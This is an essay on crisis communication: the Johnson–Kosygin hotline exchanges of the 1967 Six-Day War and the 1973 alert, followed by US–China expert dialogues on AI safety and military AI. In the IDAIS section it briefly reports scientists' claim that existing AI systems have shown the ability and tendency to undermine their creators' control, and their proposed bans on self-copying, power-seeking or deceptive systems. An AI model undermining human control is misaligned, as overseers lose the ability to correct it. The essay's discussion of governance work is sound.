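The Americans also used the link on 5 June to resend a telegram from Rusk to Gromyko that had already gone through the Moscow embassy, so some writers count nineteen messages and others twenty. The Liberty Incident, a website about the American ship that Israeli forces attacked during the war, cites a White House diary that lists nine Soviet messages and eleven American ones, which matches the table once Rusk's telegram is included. A 1968 *Reader's Digest* article, summarised in JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968), says the two sides used the link five times, which is right if it means on five days.

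The messages were short. Kosygin's averaged 99 words in Russian and Johnson's 167 in English, and none was longer than 500.

### Kosygin's first message

In his message of 5 June, Kosygin called for an end to the fighting and asked Johnson to use his influence on Israel. Johnson replied that the United States was supporting action in the Security Council, which would meet within the hour, and that he was pleased to learn that Kosygin was also using his influence for peace.

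Simon and Simon are more suspicious. They point out that Kosygin cleared up no misunderstanding, gave no new information, and wrote nothing that could not have waited a few hours and gone through an embassy. He mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had also been fighting for hours. He did not respond to Rusk's earlier telegram proposing to work through the United Nations. Before the war he had inspected the hotline machine, asked how it worked and remarked that he might need it soon. Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, at first received no new instructions.

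They infer from all this that the Soviet leaders had drafted the message before the war and sent it as a diversion. If the leaders still believed that the Arab armies could win a long war, they would have wanted to look peaceful while putting off a cease-fire.

The evidence that the message was drafted early is fairly good, but the evidence that it was a trick is weaker. Simon and Simon note that Soviet officials routinely wrote statements in advance, and a government that expected a war might prepare a message for it without any wish to deceive. They also concede that Moscow may not have known about the Syrian and Jordanian losses. American intelligence analysts took a kinder view that week, writing in a memorandum reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library that Moscow had made contact quickly to proclaim its interest in peace and, by implication, to assure Johnson that it planned no confrontation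 with the United States. Both explanations could be right. Even from a message meant to buy time for Egypt, Johnson could learn that Soviet forces were not about to join in, which he had not known when he woke up.

### The lost clause of 6 June

By the next day the Soviet leaders clearly wanted the war to stop, but the hotline helped them less than it might have because the rest of their diplomacy was slower.

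Fedorenko and Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, reached an impasse in New York late on the evening of 5 June, and Fedorenko asked for a break to consult his government. It was already early morning in Moscow, where the Politburo had decided its position during the night and its members had gone to bed. About ten hours then passed before Kosygin's message went out. At noon in Moscow, the deputy foreign minister, Vasilii Kuznetsov, discussed the message with John Guthrie, the senior American diplomat there, as if Kosygin had sent it the night before. The operators sent it an hour and a half later, and it reached Johnson at dawn in Washington.

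Kosygin now accepted the Security Council as the place to negotiate. He asked for an immediate cease-fire and withdrawal behind the prewar armistice lines. Johnson replied about five hours later that the Council had already lost a full day, and he complained that Soviet newspapers and radio were accusing the United States of taking part in the aggression. But he urged Moscow to support a draft that Goldberg had given Fedorenko the previous night. Ambassador Thompson, who was advising Johnson in Washington that week, later recalled that the draft called for a cease-fire and a prompt withdrawal. The two leaders were therefore asking for nearly the same thing, although Johnson had also made clear that free passage through the Straits of Tiran was crucial.

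Goldberg and Fedorenko were already meeting when Johnson's reply arrived in Moscow, so Fedorenko heard its contents from Goldberg. Around the same time, another deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semyonov, telephoned the Soviet mission in New York on an open line, ignoring the usual security precautions, to say that new instructions were coming. Fedorenko was to accept Goldberg's offer of a cease-fire with withdrawal or, if he could not get that, a simple cease-fire. After a short negotiation, the ambassadors agreed on the simple cease-fire. The text in the UN Security Council's record calls on the governments to take "forthwith as a first step all measures for an immediate cease-fire" and does not mention withdrawal.

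The Americans in the White House Situation Room were surprised and elated. According to Thompson, whose recollections the Office of the Historian has published, they would probably have accepted the earlier wording, including the withdrawal clause. If he was right, the Soviet Union gave up a clause it could have had, and Kosygin asked for it again on 8 June and 10 June. The clause might not have made the Israeli army withdraw, since the army did not observe even the simple cease-fire until 10 June, but it would have strengthened Moscow's case.

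Kosygin sent another hotline message that evening, about eight hours after Johnson's. Simon and Simon describe it as a curt notice that the Soviet Union had accepted the agreement in New York, which Johnson already knew. Thompson, speaking seventeen months later but with the texts of the messages in front of him, remembered that Fedorenko had agreed to a resolution Kosygin "now wanted to get away from". In Simon and Simon's version, which rests partly on the memoirs of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations, Fedorenko was following orders. In both accounts, Soviet communications were at fault. The American reply was also delayed. Johnson approved it at 7:45 p.m., but it did not go out until 8:23 and then took five minutes to arrive.

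The United States had more success over the hotline than through its embassy when it complained about accusations in the Soviet press that American planes had joined the fighting. Guthrie had already protested, and Kuznetsov had told him that not everything in the newspaper *Izvestia* was the government's official position. Johnson then told Kosygin over the hotline to check for himself, since Soviet crews knew where the American aircraft carriers were. Moscow questioned the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean, who reported that no American planes had taken part, and the accusations disappeared from the Soviet media.

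But Kosygin never told Johnson about this inquiry, so Johnson raised the matter again the next day. He blamed the false reports for attacks on American embassies and for seven Arab countries' decision to break off relations. On 10 June he was still asking Kosygin to state the facts in public. Simon and Simon suggest that Kosygin kept quiet to keep a small bargaining advantage.

The single exchange of 7 June was more routine. Kosygin explained the Soviet position and wrote that he wanted effective measures for peace, and Johnson told him what he knew about which governments were observing the cease-fire. Meanwhile, in New York, Fedorenko put forward a resolution with a deadline for the cease-fire without the customary consultation with Goldberg. He apologised the next day.

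### The USS Liberty

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American surveillance ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 people on board. For at least an hour the Americans did not know who had attacked it. The commander of the Sixth Fleet, the American naval force in the Mediterranean, declared the attackers hostile and authorised his pilots to destroy them if necessary. Soviet ships were watching the fleet, and if their crews saw American warplanes heading for Egypt, they could have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

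Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned Yuri Chernyakov, the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington, at 10:15 a.m. to say that eight aircraft from the carrier Saratoga were on their way only to investigate. He called again at 11:00 to say that the attackers had been Israeli. Johnson sent Kosygin the same information over the hotline at 11:17, and it reached Moscow at 11:24.

So the Soviet embassy knew about the aircraft an hour before Johnson used the hotline. But according to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first heard of the attack from Johnson, presumably because Chernyakov's report had to go through his ministry. News phoned to an embassy can arrive before a hotline message and still reach the leader later. Johnson's message about the planes was soon out of date. The State Department told its Moscow embassy that the Navy had recalled them by 11:25, one minute after Kosygin's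 operators received the message.

Kosygin answered at 12:20 that he had passed the information to Nasser. He called the vessel a "Liberty Type Ship", confusing its name with that of a class of wartime cargo ships. Kohler corrected this with Chernyakov by telephone, and the mistake had no consequences. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, sent Kosygin's answer to Johnson, commenting that this kind of exchange was one reason for having the link. Thompson agreed that the Americans had used the link correctly, to keep a misunderstanding from becoming a war, and thought they had made a big impression on the Russians.

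### The Soviet threat of 10 June

By 9 June Israel had beaten Egypt and Jordan and was fighting Syria on the ground. Neither side used the hotline that day while diplomats in New York argued over a new resolution. Soviet negotiators wanted its opening paragraph to mention the armistice line, which would have embarrassed the Americans, but they gave up the point after two hours of drafting. That evening the Soviet Union and its allies announced that they would do everything necessary to help the Arabs if Israel did not withdraw.

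On 10 June Moscow broke off diplomatic relations with Israel. About two hours later Kosygin wrote to Johnson that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take an "independent decision", which might lead to a catastrophic clash with the United States. Some historians have explained the diplomatic break as a compromise that Soviet leaders who wanted to intervene accepted as a substitute. Simon and Simon point out that the threat came after the break, which counts against this explanation.

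The Office of the Historian gives the times of the six messages that followed one another that morning, all in Washington time.

| Sent | From | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | Kosygin | Israel must stop within hours, or the Soviet Union will act, if necessary by military means |
| 9:39 | Johnson | Israel has promised to stop and says that the firing has ended; please press Syria |
| 9:44 | Kosygin | That is untrue; Israel is advancing on Damascus |
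| 10:58 | Johnson | Israel denies any advance on Damascus and regards the cease-fire as in effect |
| 11:31 | Kosygin | Damascus reports an Israeli offensive around Kuneitra |
| 11:58 | Johnson | The fighting appears to be ending |

Johnson met his advisers in the Situation Room throughout. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". He was struck by how much more the Soviet leaders seemed to care about Syria than about Egypt, and he worried that they suspected the Americans of wanting to bring down the Syrian government. That suspicion would have been mistaken but not absurd. Thompson later recalled that nobody had suggested letting the Israelis go on to Damascus during the crisis, but that some senior officials had wondered afterwards whether they should have.

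The advisers also discussed whether Kosygin was testing them. An overly polite reply might look like backing down, while a counter-threat would escalate the crisis. Johnson chose a calm answer. Harold Saunders recorded in *Memorandum for the Record* (1968) that Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, remembered never having heard such low voices at a meeting of that kind.

Neither leader had reliable information about the battlefield. The United States no longer had an embassy in Syria, so Helms tried to reach friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus. Johnson passed on an Israeli assurance that the firing had stopped, but his advisers thought the Israelis were probably still advancing. At 10 a.m. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that the assurance "had better be" correct, because the Americans had already passed it to the Russians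 and American credibility was at stake.

Kosygin's information was not much better, even though he wrote that he was in constant contact with Damascus. He disputed Johnson's first reply only five minutes after the American operators had sent it, which left him no time to check. At 9:44 he reported that the Israelis were advancing on Damascus with tanks, aircraft and artillery. Less than two hours later he put the fighting around Kuneitra, a town on the Golan Heights well short of Damascus. The Americans learned from watching the Security Council on television that Israel had accepted the UN's cease-fire arrangements, and McGeorge Bundy put the news into Johnson's next message.

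The Americans also sent a signal by moving the Sixth Fleet. While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara asked whether to turn the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow at once. Johnson approved the turn when he came back. The written order went out at 11:22, with instructions not to tell the press why the ships were moving, and a later order kept them west of a set line. Some historians believe that the fleet made the Soviet leaders back down. Simon and Simon reply that the orders went out too late to matter. The timing supports them, because Kosygin sent his last and mildest message nine minutes after the written order.

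The threat may have helped the Soviet Union. Katzenbach pressed the Israeli ambassador harder because of it and told him the Soviets were "saber rattling". But Rusk had sent Israel an urgent message the night before, and Israeli ministers had answered that they hoped to stop within hours. Simon and Simon call Kosygin's message a reckless gamble that succeeded mainly because the Americans stayed calm.

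### What the link could not do

Two weeks later, at Glassboro, Johnson praised Kosygin for having begun the exchange and said that together they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Both men repeatedly returned to the hotline in their talks. Simon and Simon agree that the exchange about the Liberty and the final messages of 10 June reduced the danger, but note that Kosygin had also used the link to gain time, hide his intentions, assign blame and threaten.

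Kosygin did not seem to regard the hotline as anything special. He declined Johnson's proposal for annual summits, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. Simon and Simon fear that such everyday use makes the hotline a weaker sign that a message is urgent. Thompson's recollections qualify their view a little, because the Russians took at least some trouble over the ceremony, asking more than once before the first exchange when the president would be at the machine.

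The link was also poor for bargaining. The two heads of government could state their positions in short letters but could hardly adjust them, because each had to consult colleagues and wait for a translation. The cease-fire resolutions came from ambassadors at the United Nations, who could try out a phrase, hear an objection and change the wording in the same conversation. A voice or video link would be quicker, but Simon and Simon think it would bring back the danger of misunderstanding and make a remark harder to disown.

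Another problem was that the hotline exchange moved faster than informal contacts. On 10 June a KGB officer named Boris Sedov had lunch in Washington with Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official he had met in May. Sedov's superiors had told him to find out informally how the United States would react if the Soviet Union intervened. By the time they ate, the leaders had finished their exchange. Simon and Simon argue that if it had gone badly, Moscow would have acted without the answer Sedov had been sent to get.

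The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that his report would have arrived in time on a slower day. In 1962 Feklisov's report of his lunch with Scali took almost a day to reach the Soviet foreign ministry. A private conversation is useful mainly when a leader is willing to wait for a report of it, and Kosygin had set a deadline of a few hours. The hotline made such a short deadline practical, and he might have been slower to set one if he had expected an answer to take until evening. But once he had set it, only a fast link allowed Johnson to reply in time, which helped to defuse the ultimatum.

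Simon and Simon therefore recommend faster communication within each government's diplomatic service, so that ambassadors can keep up with their leaders. That would have helped Fedorenko on 6 June. It would help less with the allies whose fate is under discussion, who are also left out of fast links. On 10 June Washington and Moscow were each passing on demands to a small state that was still fighting, and neither of those states could take part in the exchange.

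### The alert of October 1973

The next known use of the hotline was in 1971. It was used in a Middle East war again after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur in October 1973.

By this time the two governments knew each other far better. Nixon and Brezhnev had met at summits, and Kissinger, now secretary of state, had been meeting Dobrynin privately for more than four years. On 20 October Kissinger flew to Moscow and worked out the terms of a cease-fire with Brezhnev. The Security Council adopted it on 22 October, but the fighting went on, and Israeli troops cut off an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal.

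On 24 October Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers send forces to the region together, and warned that Moscow was considering sending troops by itself. American officials thought a joint deployment would be disastrous. Nixon was preoccupied with Watergate, and his aides believed he was drinking heavily. Kissinger and the other aides raised the readiness of American forces, then sent Brezhnev a calm reply. According to eNCA, the Soviet leaders noticed the alert and backed down.

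Accounts differ on how Brezhnev's warning was sent. eNCA says it came over the hotline. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that Dobrynin read it to him over the telephone that evening, and that the American answer went back through Dobrynin. Kissinger's account is the better evidence because he took the call, whereas eNCA was summarising sixty years of the hotline's history in a short article. The hotline does seem to have carried complaints about the broken cease-fire the day before. If so, the most dangerous message of the war went through Dobrynin even though the leaders had a working direct line.

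A telephone call from an ambassador had an advantage over a teletype message because Kissinger could ask Dobrynin what Brezhnev meant, and he had years of experience in judging Dobrynin's answers. The Americans still put their forces on alert. Whether the alert was a mistake depends on whether Brezhnev intended to send troops. The claim that Brezhnev backed down relies on transcripts of Kissinger's conversations, which are good evidence of what Kissinger believed but much weaker evidence of what the Soviet leaders had decided, so they may have given up a plan or never had one.

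Comparison with 1967 gives little support to the view that acquaintance prevents alarm. Johnson and Kosygin had not yet met when Kosygin threatened to use force, and Johnson answered with a calm letter and a discreet movement of ships. In 1973 American officials who had negotiated with their Soviet counterparts for years answered a similar threat with a much larger military signal. The circumstances differed, however. Johnson was in charge of his government and Nixon may not have been, and the 1973 threat came after a cease-fire that Kissinger had personally arranged. Acquaintance did not prevent the 1973 crisis, but it may have softened it, because Kissinger and Dobrynin could keep talking during the alert.

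American presidents later used the hotline for threats of their own. Jimmy Carter sent Brezhnev what he called the sharpest message of his presidency after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The next year he warned of "serious consequences" if they invaded Poland. The Soviets did not invade, but their leaders had other reasons to stay out. By 2008 a secure email link had replaced the older equipment. Barack Obama used the line in 2016 to protest alleged Russian interference in the American election. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Washington also sent CIA director William Burns to deliver some of its most important warnings face to face.

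### Where the scientists were

No known record shows an expert network playing a part in either war. Simon and Simon's list of direct contacts for 1967 names leaders, ministers, diplomats and two KGB officers. It covers official contacts, so it would probably miss a telephone call between physicists. But the records of the Situation Room meetings do not mention any adviser passing on something he had heard from a Soviet scientist.

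Some people who had taken part in expert talks were in government during the two wars. Rostow, who had taken part in Pugwash, was in the Situation Room on 10 June 1967, and Kissinger, who had attended the Doty group's talks, was secretary of state by October 1973. But both wars fell in long gaps between the Doty group's meetings.

Even an active group would have had little to offer on 10 June. Johnson and Kosygin were arguing about where the Israeli tanks were, and physicists in Moscow or Cambridge could not have known. The White House also had to judge how serious the Russian wording was and why Syria mattered so much to the Soviet leaders. Thompson was suited to that task because he had spent years as ambassador in Moscow.

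## The AI dialogues: who takes part and what they have produced

Two groups of Chinese and Western specialists have met often enough to count as standing expert networks on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023 and have been held five times, bring together computer scientists who fear that people could lose control of AI. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run the other group. It began in 2019, consists mainly of former officials and security scholars, and had held fourteen rounds by June 2026.

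Between 2022 and the spring of 2024, Chinese and Western participants held eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI, two of them on the safety and governance of the most advanced systems. The number has grown since, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. AI also comes up in broader talks. Former officials, academics and business people discussed semiconductors in Beijing in October 2025, at the eighth round of a series described in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In August 2026, the Asia Society took part in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing, where Chinese government agencies had AI on the agenda alongside trade and political trust (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)).

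### The scientists' dialogue

Four people founded IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The group first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, now runs the meetings with local partners.

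The founders present their work as a successor to the scientists' diplomacy of the Cold War. In Beijing in 2024 the participants wrote that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that people needed to coordinate again. Each meeting ends with a public statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* summarises the first four statements and lists everyone who signed them, so readers can count how many people came back.

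| Meeting | Signatories | Had signed before | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 31 October 2023 | 19 | – | Coordinated research and policy on dangerous AI |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | 11 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | 16 | Emergency agreements and proof of safety from developers |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | 21 | Verifiable red lines and safeguards against deceptive AI |

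The Beijing red lines were the most concrete early proposal. The signatories wanted governments to ban the development of systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The ban would also cover systems that would help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

In Venice they turned to enforcement and emergencies. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. Experts and safety authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans, and countries could refuse market access to companies that ignored the standards, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. These ideas come closest to the ready-made proposals a government might want in a crisis. But the signatories asked others to write the contingency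 plans, so the text was not ready for a negotiator to sign, as the 1962 drafts of the test ban were.

When they met in Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They saw this as evidence for one of the dangers. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, an international body to verify compliance with the red lines, and more research on systems designed to be safe from the outset.

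The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) records. This time the participants focused on people misusing AI. They warned that within a year non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and that the danger of biological misuse would follow soon after. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists their priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on advanced models, and improving their evaluation.

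The dialogue has a stable core, although many people come only once. Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four statements, and thirty of them signed only one. Six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, and Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum. Signatures don't fully reflect attendance, since Zhang took part in Venice but is not among the signatories. The share of returning signatories rose from under half in Beijing to about two thirds in Shanghai, so more participants now know one another.

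Few of the signatories have held high office in foreign or defence policy. The main Chinese exception is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Staff of a Chinese state telecommunications research institute also signed. An official of Singapore's media and communications authority signed in Venice, which brought that meeting close to Track 1.5. The Americans are mostly professors, researchers and heads of non-profits.

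People from some frontier laboratories, the companies and institutes that build the most advanced AI models, have taken part. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed the Beijing statement. Zhipu's chief scientist signed the Venice statement, and a co-founder of another Chinese developer, Stepfun, signed the Shanghai statement. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American company Anthropic who is also a university professor, signed both the Venice and Shanghai statements, but his signature does not commit Anthropic to anything. No signatory of the first four statements listed OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba as an employer.

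Contact continues between meetings, at least for the organisers. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua for discussions with Yao and others. Such visits would help to maintain a network during a quiet period, as Doty's cables and visits to Moscow did in the 1960s. They are weaker evidence that Bengio and Yao could reach each other's governments in a day.

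### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy started talking about military AI when few diplomats were interested in it. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, recalled that the idea came out of a session on AI at a Beijing conference in July 2019, after which Brookings approached Fu Ying. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) dates the first three meetings to October 2019 in Beijing, February 2020 in Munich and October 2020 online. John Allen, a retired American general, then headed Brookings. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, paid for the talks.

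Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, feared an arms race in which each country invested because the other did, without knowing the other's intentions. He and his colleagues also noticed that rules about nuclear weapons had often begun between the two strongest powers before spreading to others. If China and the United States could agree on something about AI, other countries might follow.

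The members have more government experience than the IDAIS scientists. Colin Kahl, who led the American team from about 2023, had been under secretary of defence for policy in the Biden administration. Ryan Hass, who moderates the dialogue's public events, had handled relations with China in government, and R. David Edelman had also been an official. On the Chinese side, Xiao has taken part from the beginning and draws on a pool of more than twenty specialists who meet among themselves between rounds. Brookings describes the teams as consistent, and Edelman and Hass were still taking part in 2026, the dialogue's seventh year.

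The frontier laboratories are less visible in this group, and the members who speak in public come from universities and think tanks. The group's clearest link to the people who build the systems is Meserole, who left Brookings to head the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

At first the participants wrote memos to each other before each meeting. Meserole thought the most useful ones explained how each side thought AI systems could fail. If American or Chinese officers believe that the other country's military does not understand these failures and will field unreliable weapons early, they have a reason to rush their own tests to avoid falling behind. A memo showing that the other side knows the dangers weakens the argument for rushing. Meserole said this had helped his group answer people who wanted to deploy military AI quickly, but he did not name anyone who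 had changed a decision.

The group also used imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution in California, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, but didn't specify which country it belonged to. Participants could then discuss, without having to defend their own government, how to stop an escalation that neither side wanted. Later they played in mixed teams. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what each side considered most dangerous.

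Participants in these exercises practise hearing how the other side reasons under pressure. Ambassador Thompson used a similar skill in the Situation Room in June 1967, when he judged how seriously to take a Russian phrase. But the participants are scholars and former officials playing a game, and serving officers in a real crisis may reason differently.

They also disagree about where the technology is going. In January 2025, several Chinese members doubted that building ever larger language models, the dominant method, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human abilities across most tasks). Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, thought it would not. Xiao said Chinese experts were fiercely divided. These disagreements make the group only loosely an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The label fits the core of IDAIS better, partly because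 people who doubt the danger are unlikely to sign a statement about it.

The main joint product is a glossary. Early on, the two teams found that they were using the same terms differently. They began with six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction, and set out the definitions each government's agencies had published instead of writing compromise definitions. The first part came out in August 2024. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count three glossary reports by June 2026. They also list loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks among the topics that Chinese and American experts discuss in Track II talks, so these talks now overlap in subject with IDAIS.

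Members have recently turned to what would happen after an accident. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: a machine fails or a government uses it provocatively; the machine acts; the action causes harm; and the injured state responds, possibly with AI-enabled weapons that can also fail. She distinguishes measures that make such a crisis less likely from measures that reduce the damage once one has begun.

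Kahl answered her with a list of things the two governments could agree on, including a shared classification of failures, standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform does something unintended, and notice of military exercises that involve such systems. He also wanted both governments to promise never to use AI to imitate each other's official communications, and to agree on ways to verify that a voice or text on a crisis line is genuine. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese team, wanted crisis channels to include technical checks that could distinguish a malfunction from an attack. Kahl conceded that verification would be very hard, because an outside observer can't easily see whether a drone or a satellite has AI software.

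Unlike the Venice statement, these proposals come from people who have worked with the offices that would have to carry them out. But the proposals are still only a list of headings, so a negotiator would have to decide who sends a notice, how quickly, and what counts as an AI-enabled platform.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have come close to claiming credit. Opening a public event two months later, Kahl said that agreement on human control of nuclear launch had emerged from the discussions, and that his group was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went further and traced the progress to the glossary.

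The documents support Kahl's chronology. In the spring of 2024, a few weeks before the first official US–China talks on AI, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams had reached a common understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts therefore had the principle in writing at least six months before the presidents did. Forrest's explanation is less convincing, because the agreement on nuclear weapons came before the published glossary and none of the first six terms was specifically nuclear.

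No published document comparable to Khrushchev's 1962 letter about the seismic stations shows how the principle passed from the experts to the presidents. The idea that humans should decide is also not distinctive enough to be traced to the experts by its content. Officials could have reached it by themselves, and the American government had already adopted it for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

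The remaining question is therefore why the Chinese government agreed, and the Chinese participants claim little credit for that. In June 2026, Sun wrote that the two leaders had reached the consensus after the official talks had begun, and he called Track II an important supplementary channel. He may have been modest because a Chinese scholar has good reason to credit his president, but his account does not support the view that the dialogue was decisive. The dialogue may have helped by giving Chinese officials some confidence that an American proposal on this subject was not a trap.

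Accounts of the agreement also differ on how much it covers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes it as a limit on integrating AI into the control systems for nuclear weapons. Kahl, more cautiously, describes it as a commitment about decisions to use the weapons. Governments could keep that commitment and still use AI to detect an attack or to advise the person who decides. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and Kahl has proposed that each side also promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's systems.

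### Other signs of influence

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, IDAIS participants presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organisers said the officials were enthusiastic. Participants presented the Shanghai statement in the same way. According to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, also discussed AI safety in private meetings in China. The statement was released alongside the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the conference organisers published an action plan with detailed proposals on safety, though it was unclear how anyone would carry it out. A government already preparing the plan would have been glad to receive visitors who agreed with it.

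*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, goes further and claims that the consensus statements informed later official negotiations. That is possible, but only a negotiating text or a negotiator's account could show which part of a statement anyone had used.

Access to the American government is harder still to document. The researchers who attend Track II dialogues and the specialists who brief Congress on AI are largely separate groups, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a related problem inside both governments, where the people with authority are often not the ones who know most about testing advanced models. A scientist who persuades a foreign counterpart may find that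 neither of them knows an official who can act.

The participants make fairly modest claims about the dialogues. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman said that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, and depend on outsiders to explore ideas that a government can pick up or disown. He did not think Track II could ever claim better access than official talks. Hass said that some rounds had seemed to achieve nothing and others had suddenly moved forward. Xiao had earlier admitted that tension between the countries made progress difficult and that new sanctions made it harder. In a September 2026 article on the Tsinghua CISS website, she argued that experts had already discussed many of the technical issues and that the main remaining obstacle was political.

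### Advice to organisers, and what can go wrong

On 31 October 2023, the day of the Ditchley meeting, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to running such dialogues. Heide now organises IDAIS. The guide draws on research about earlier unofficial diplomacy and advises organisers to find funders whom neither side distrusts, meet in a neutral country, keep secret who said what, and get participants to work on shared technical questions instead of bargaining. It also recommends making sure participants understand how little influence each may have at home. Otherwise a scientist may feel deceived when a colleague's company does the opposite of what the colleague recommended.

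They thought that how often to invite the same people depended on the case. Inviting new people creates more acquaintances, whereas repeated meetings create closer ones. If the purpose is to have somebody to call in an emergency, closeness matters more, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group probably has the better balance.

They also expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer links to their government than the Americans had to theirs, as was true of Soviet scientists at Pugwash, and thought this might limit what the Chinese participants could say.

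The dialogues differ in how they handle publicity. A published summary can show each country that the other's experts are worried too, which weakens the argument that safety measures are pointless because the rival will ignore them. Keeping names secret makes it easier for cautious people to attend. IDAIS publishes a statement and its signatories after each meeting. The Brookings–Tsinghua group kept quiet at first, though Fu and Allen wrote about it fourteen months after the first meeting, slightly sooner than Meserole's memory that it published nothing for a few years would suggest. Public statements can also tempt eminent signatories to gain a reputation for caring about safety without changing anything in their laboratories, which discreet talks avoid.

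Guest and colleagues warned that a badly run dialogue could do harm by leaving participants more excited about powerful AI or more worried about losing the race. They therefore suggested steering scientists away from military uses, where people tend to assume that one country's gain is the other's loss. Brookings and Tsinghua focused entirely on military uses. Their participants were security specialists who already thought in those terms, and Schneider's scenarios without named countries were one way to manage the problem.

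Attending could also harm the participants. Critics at home might accuse them of helping an adversary, or officials might resent private citizens who seemed to be conducting foreign policy. Cautious people would then lose influence over AI in their own country. American scientists at Pugwash had feared the same thing in 1960. Inviting people from third countries makes a dialogue look less like a private deal between rivals, and IDAIS has done this from the start.

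Technical secrets pose the hardest problem. A chance remark may help the other side build a more powerful system, which could speed up development and leave less time to make such systems safe. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes this risk from that of revealing how capable one's own country's systems already are, which a government may want to hide for national security. Guest and colleagues, in an earlier report from the institute, recommended rules against sharing technical details, choosing participants carefully so that they would follow those rules, and keeping discussion conceptual. Even so, companies that fear leaks may keep away their staff, who know most about how the newest systems behave.

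## Whether these contacts would matter in an AI crisis

The AI companies' absence from the dialogues would matter less if their governments could get the facts from them and pass them to each other quickly. In 2026 Washington and Beijing began setting up an official channel for this. The better it works, the less scientists' foreign contacts can add in an emergency.

### Official talks since 2024

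American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent foreign policy staff, so the Americans had no counterparts who tested new models at Chinese laboratories. The talks lapsed, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

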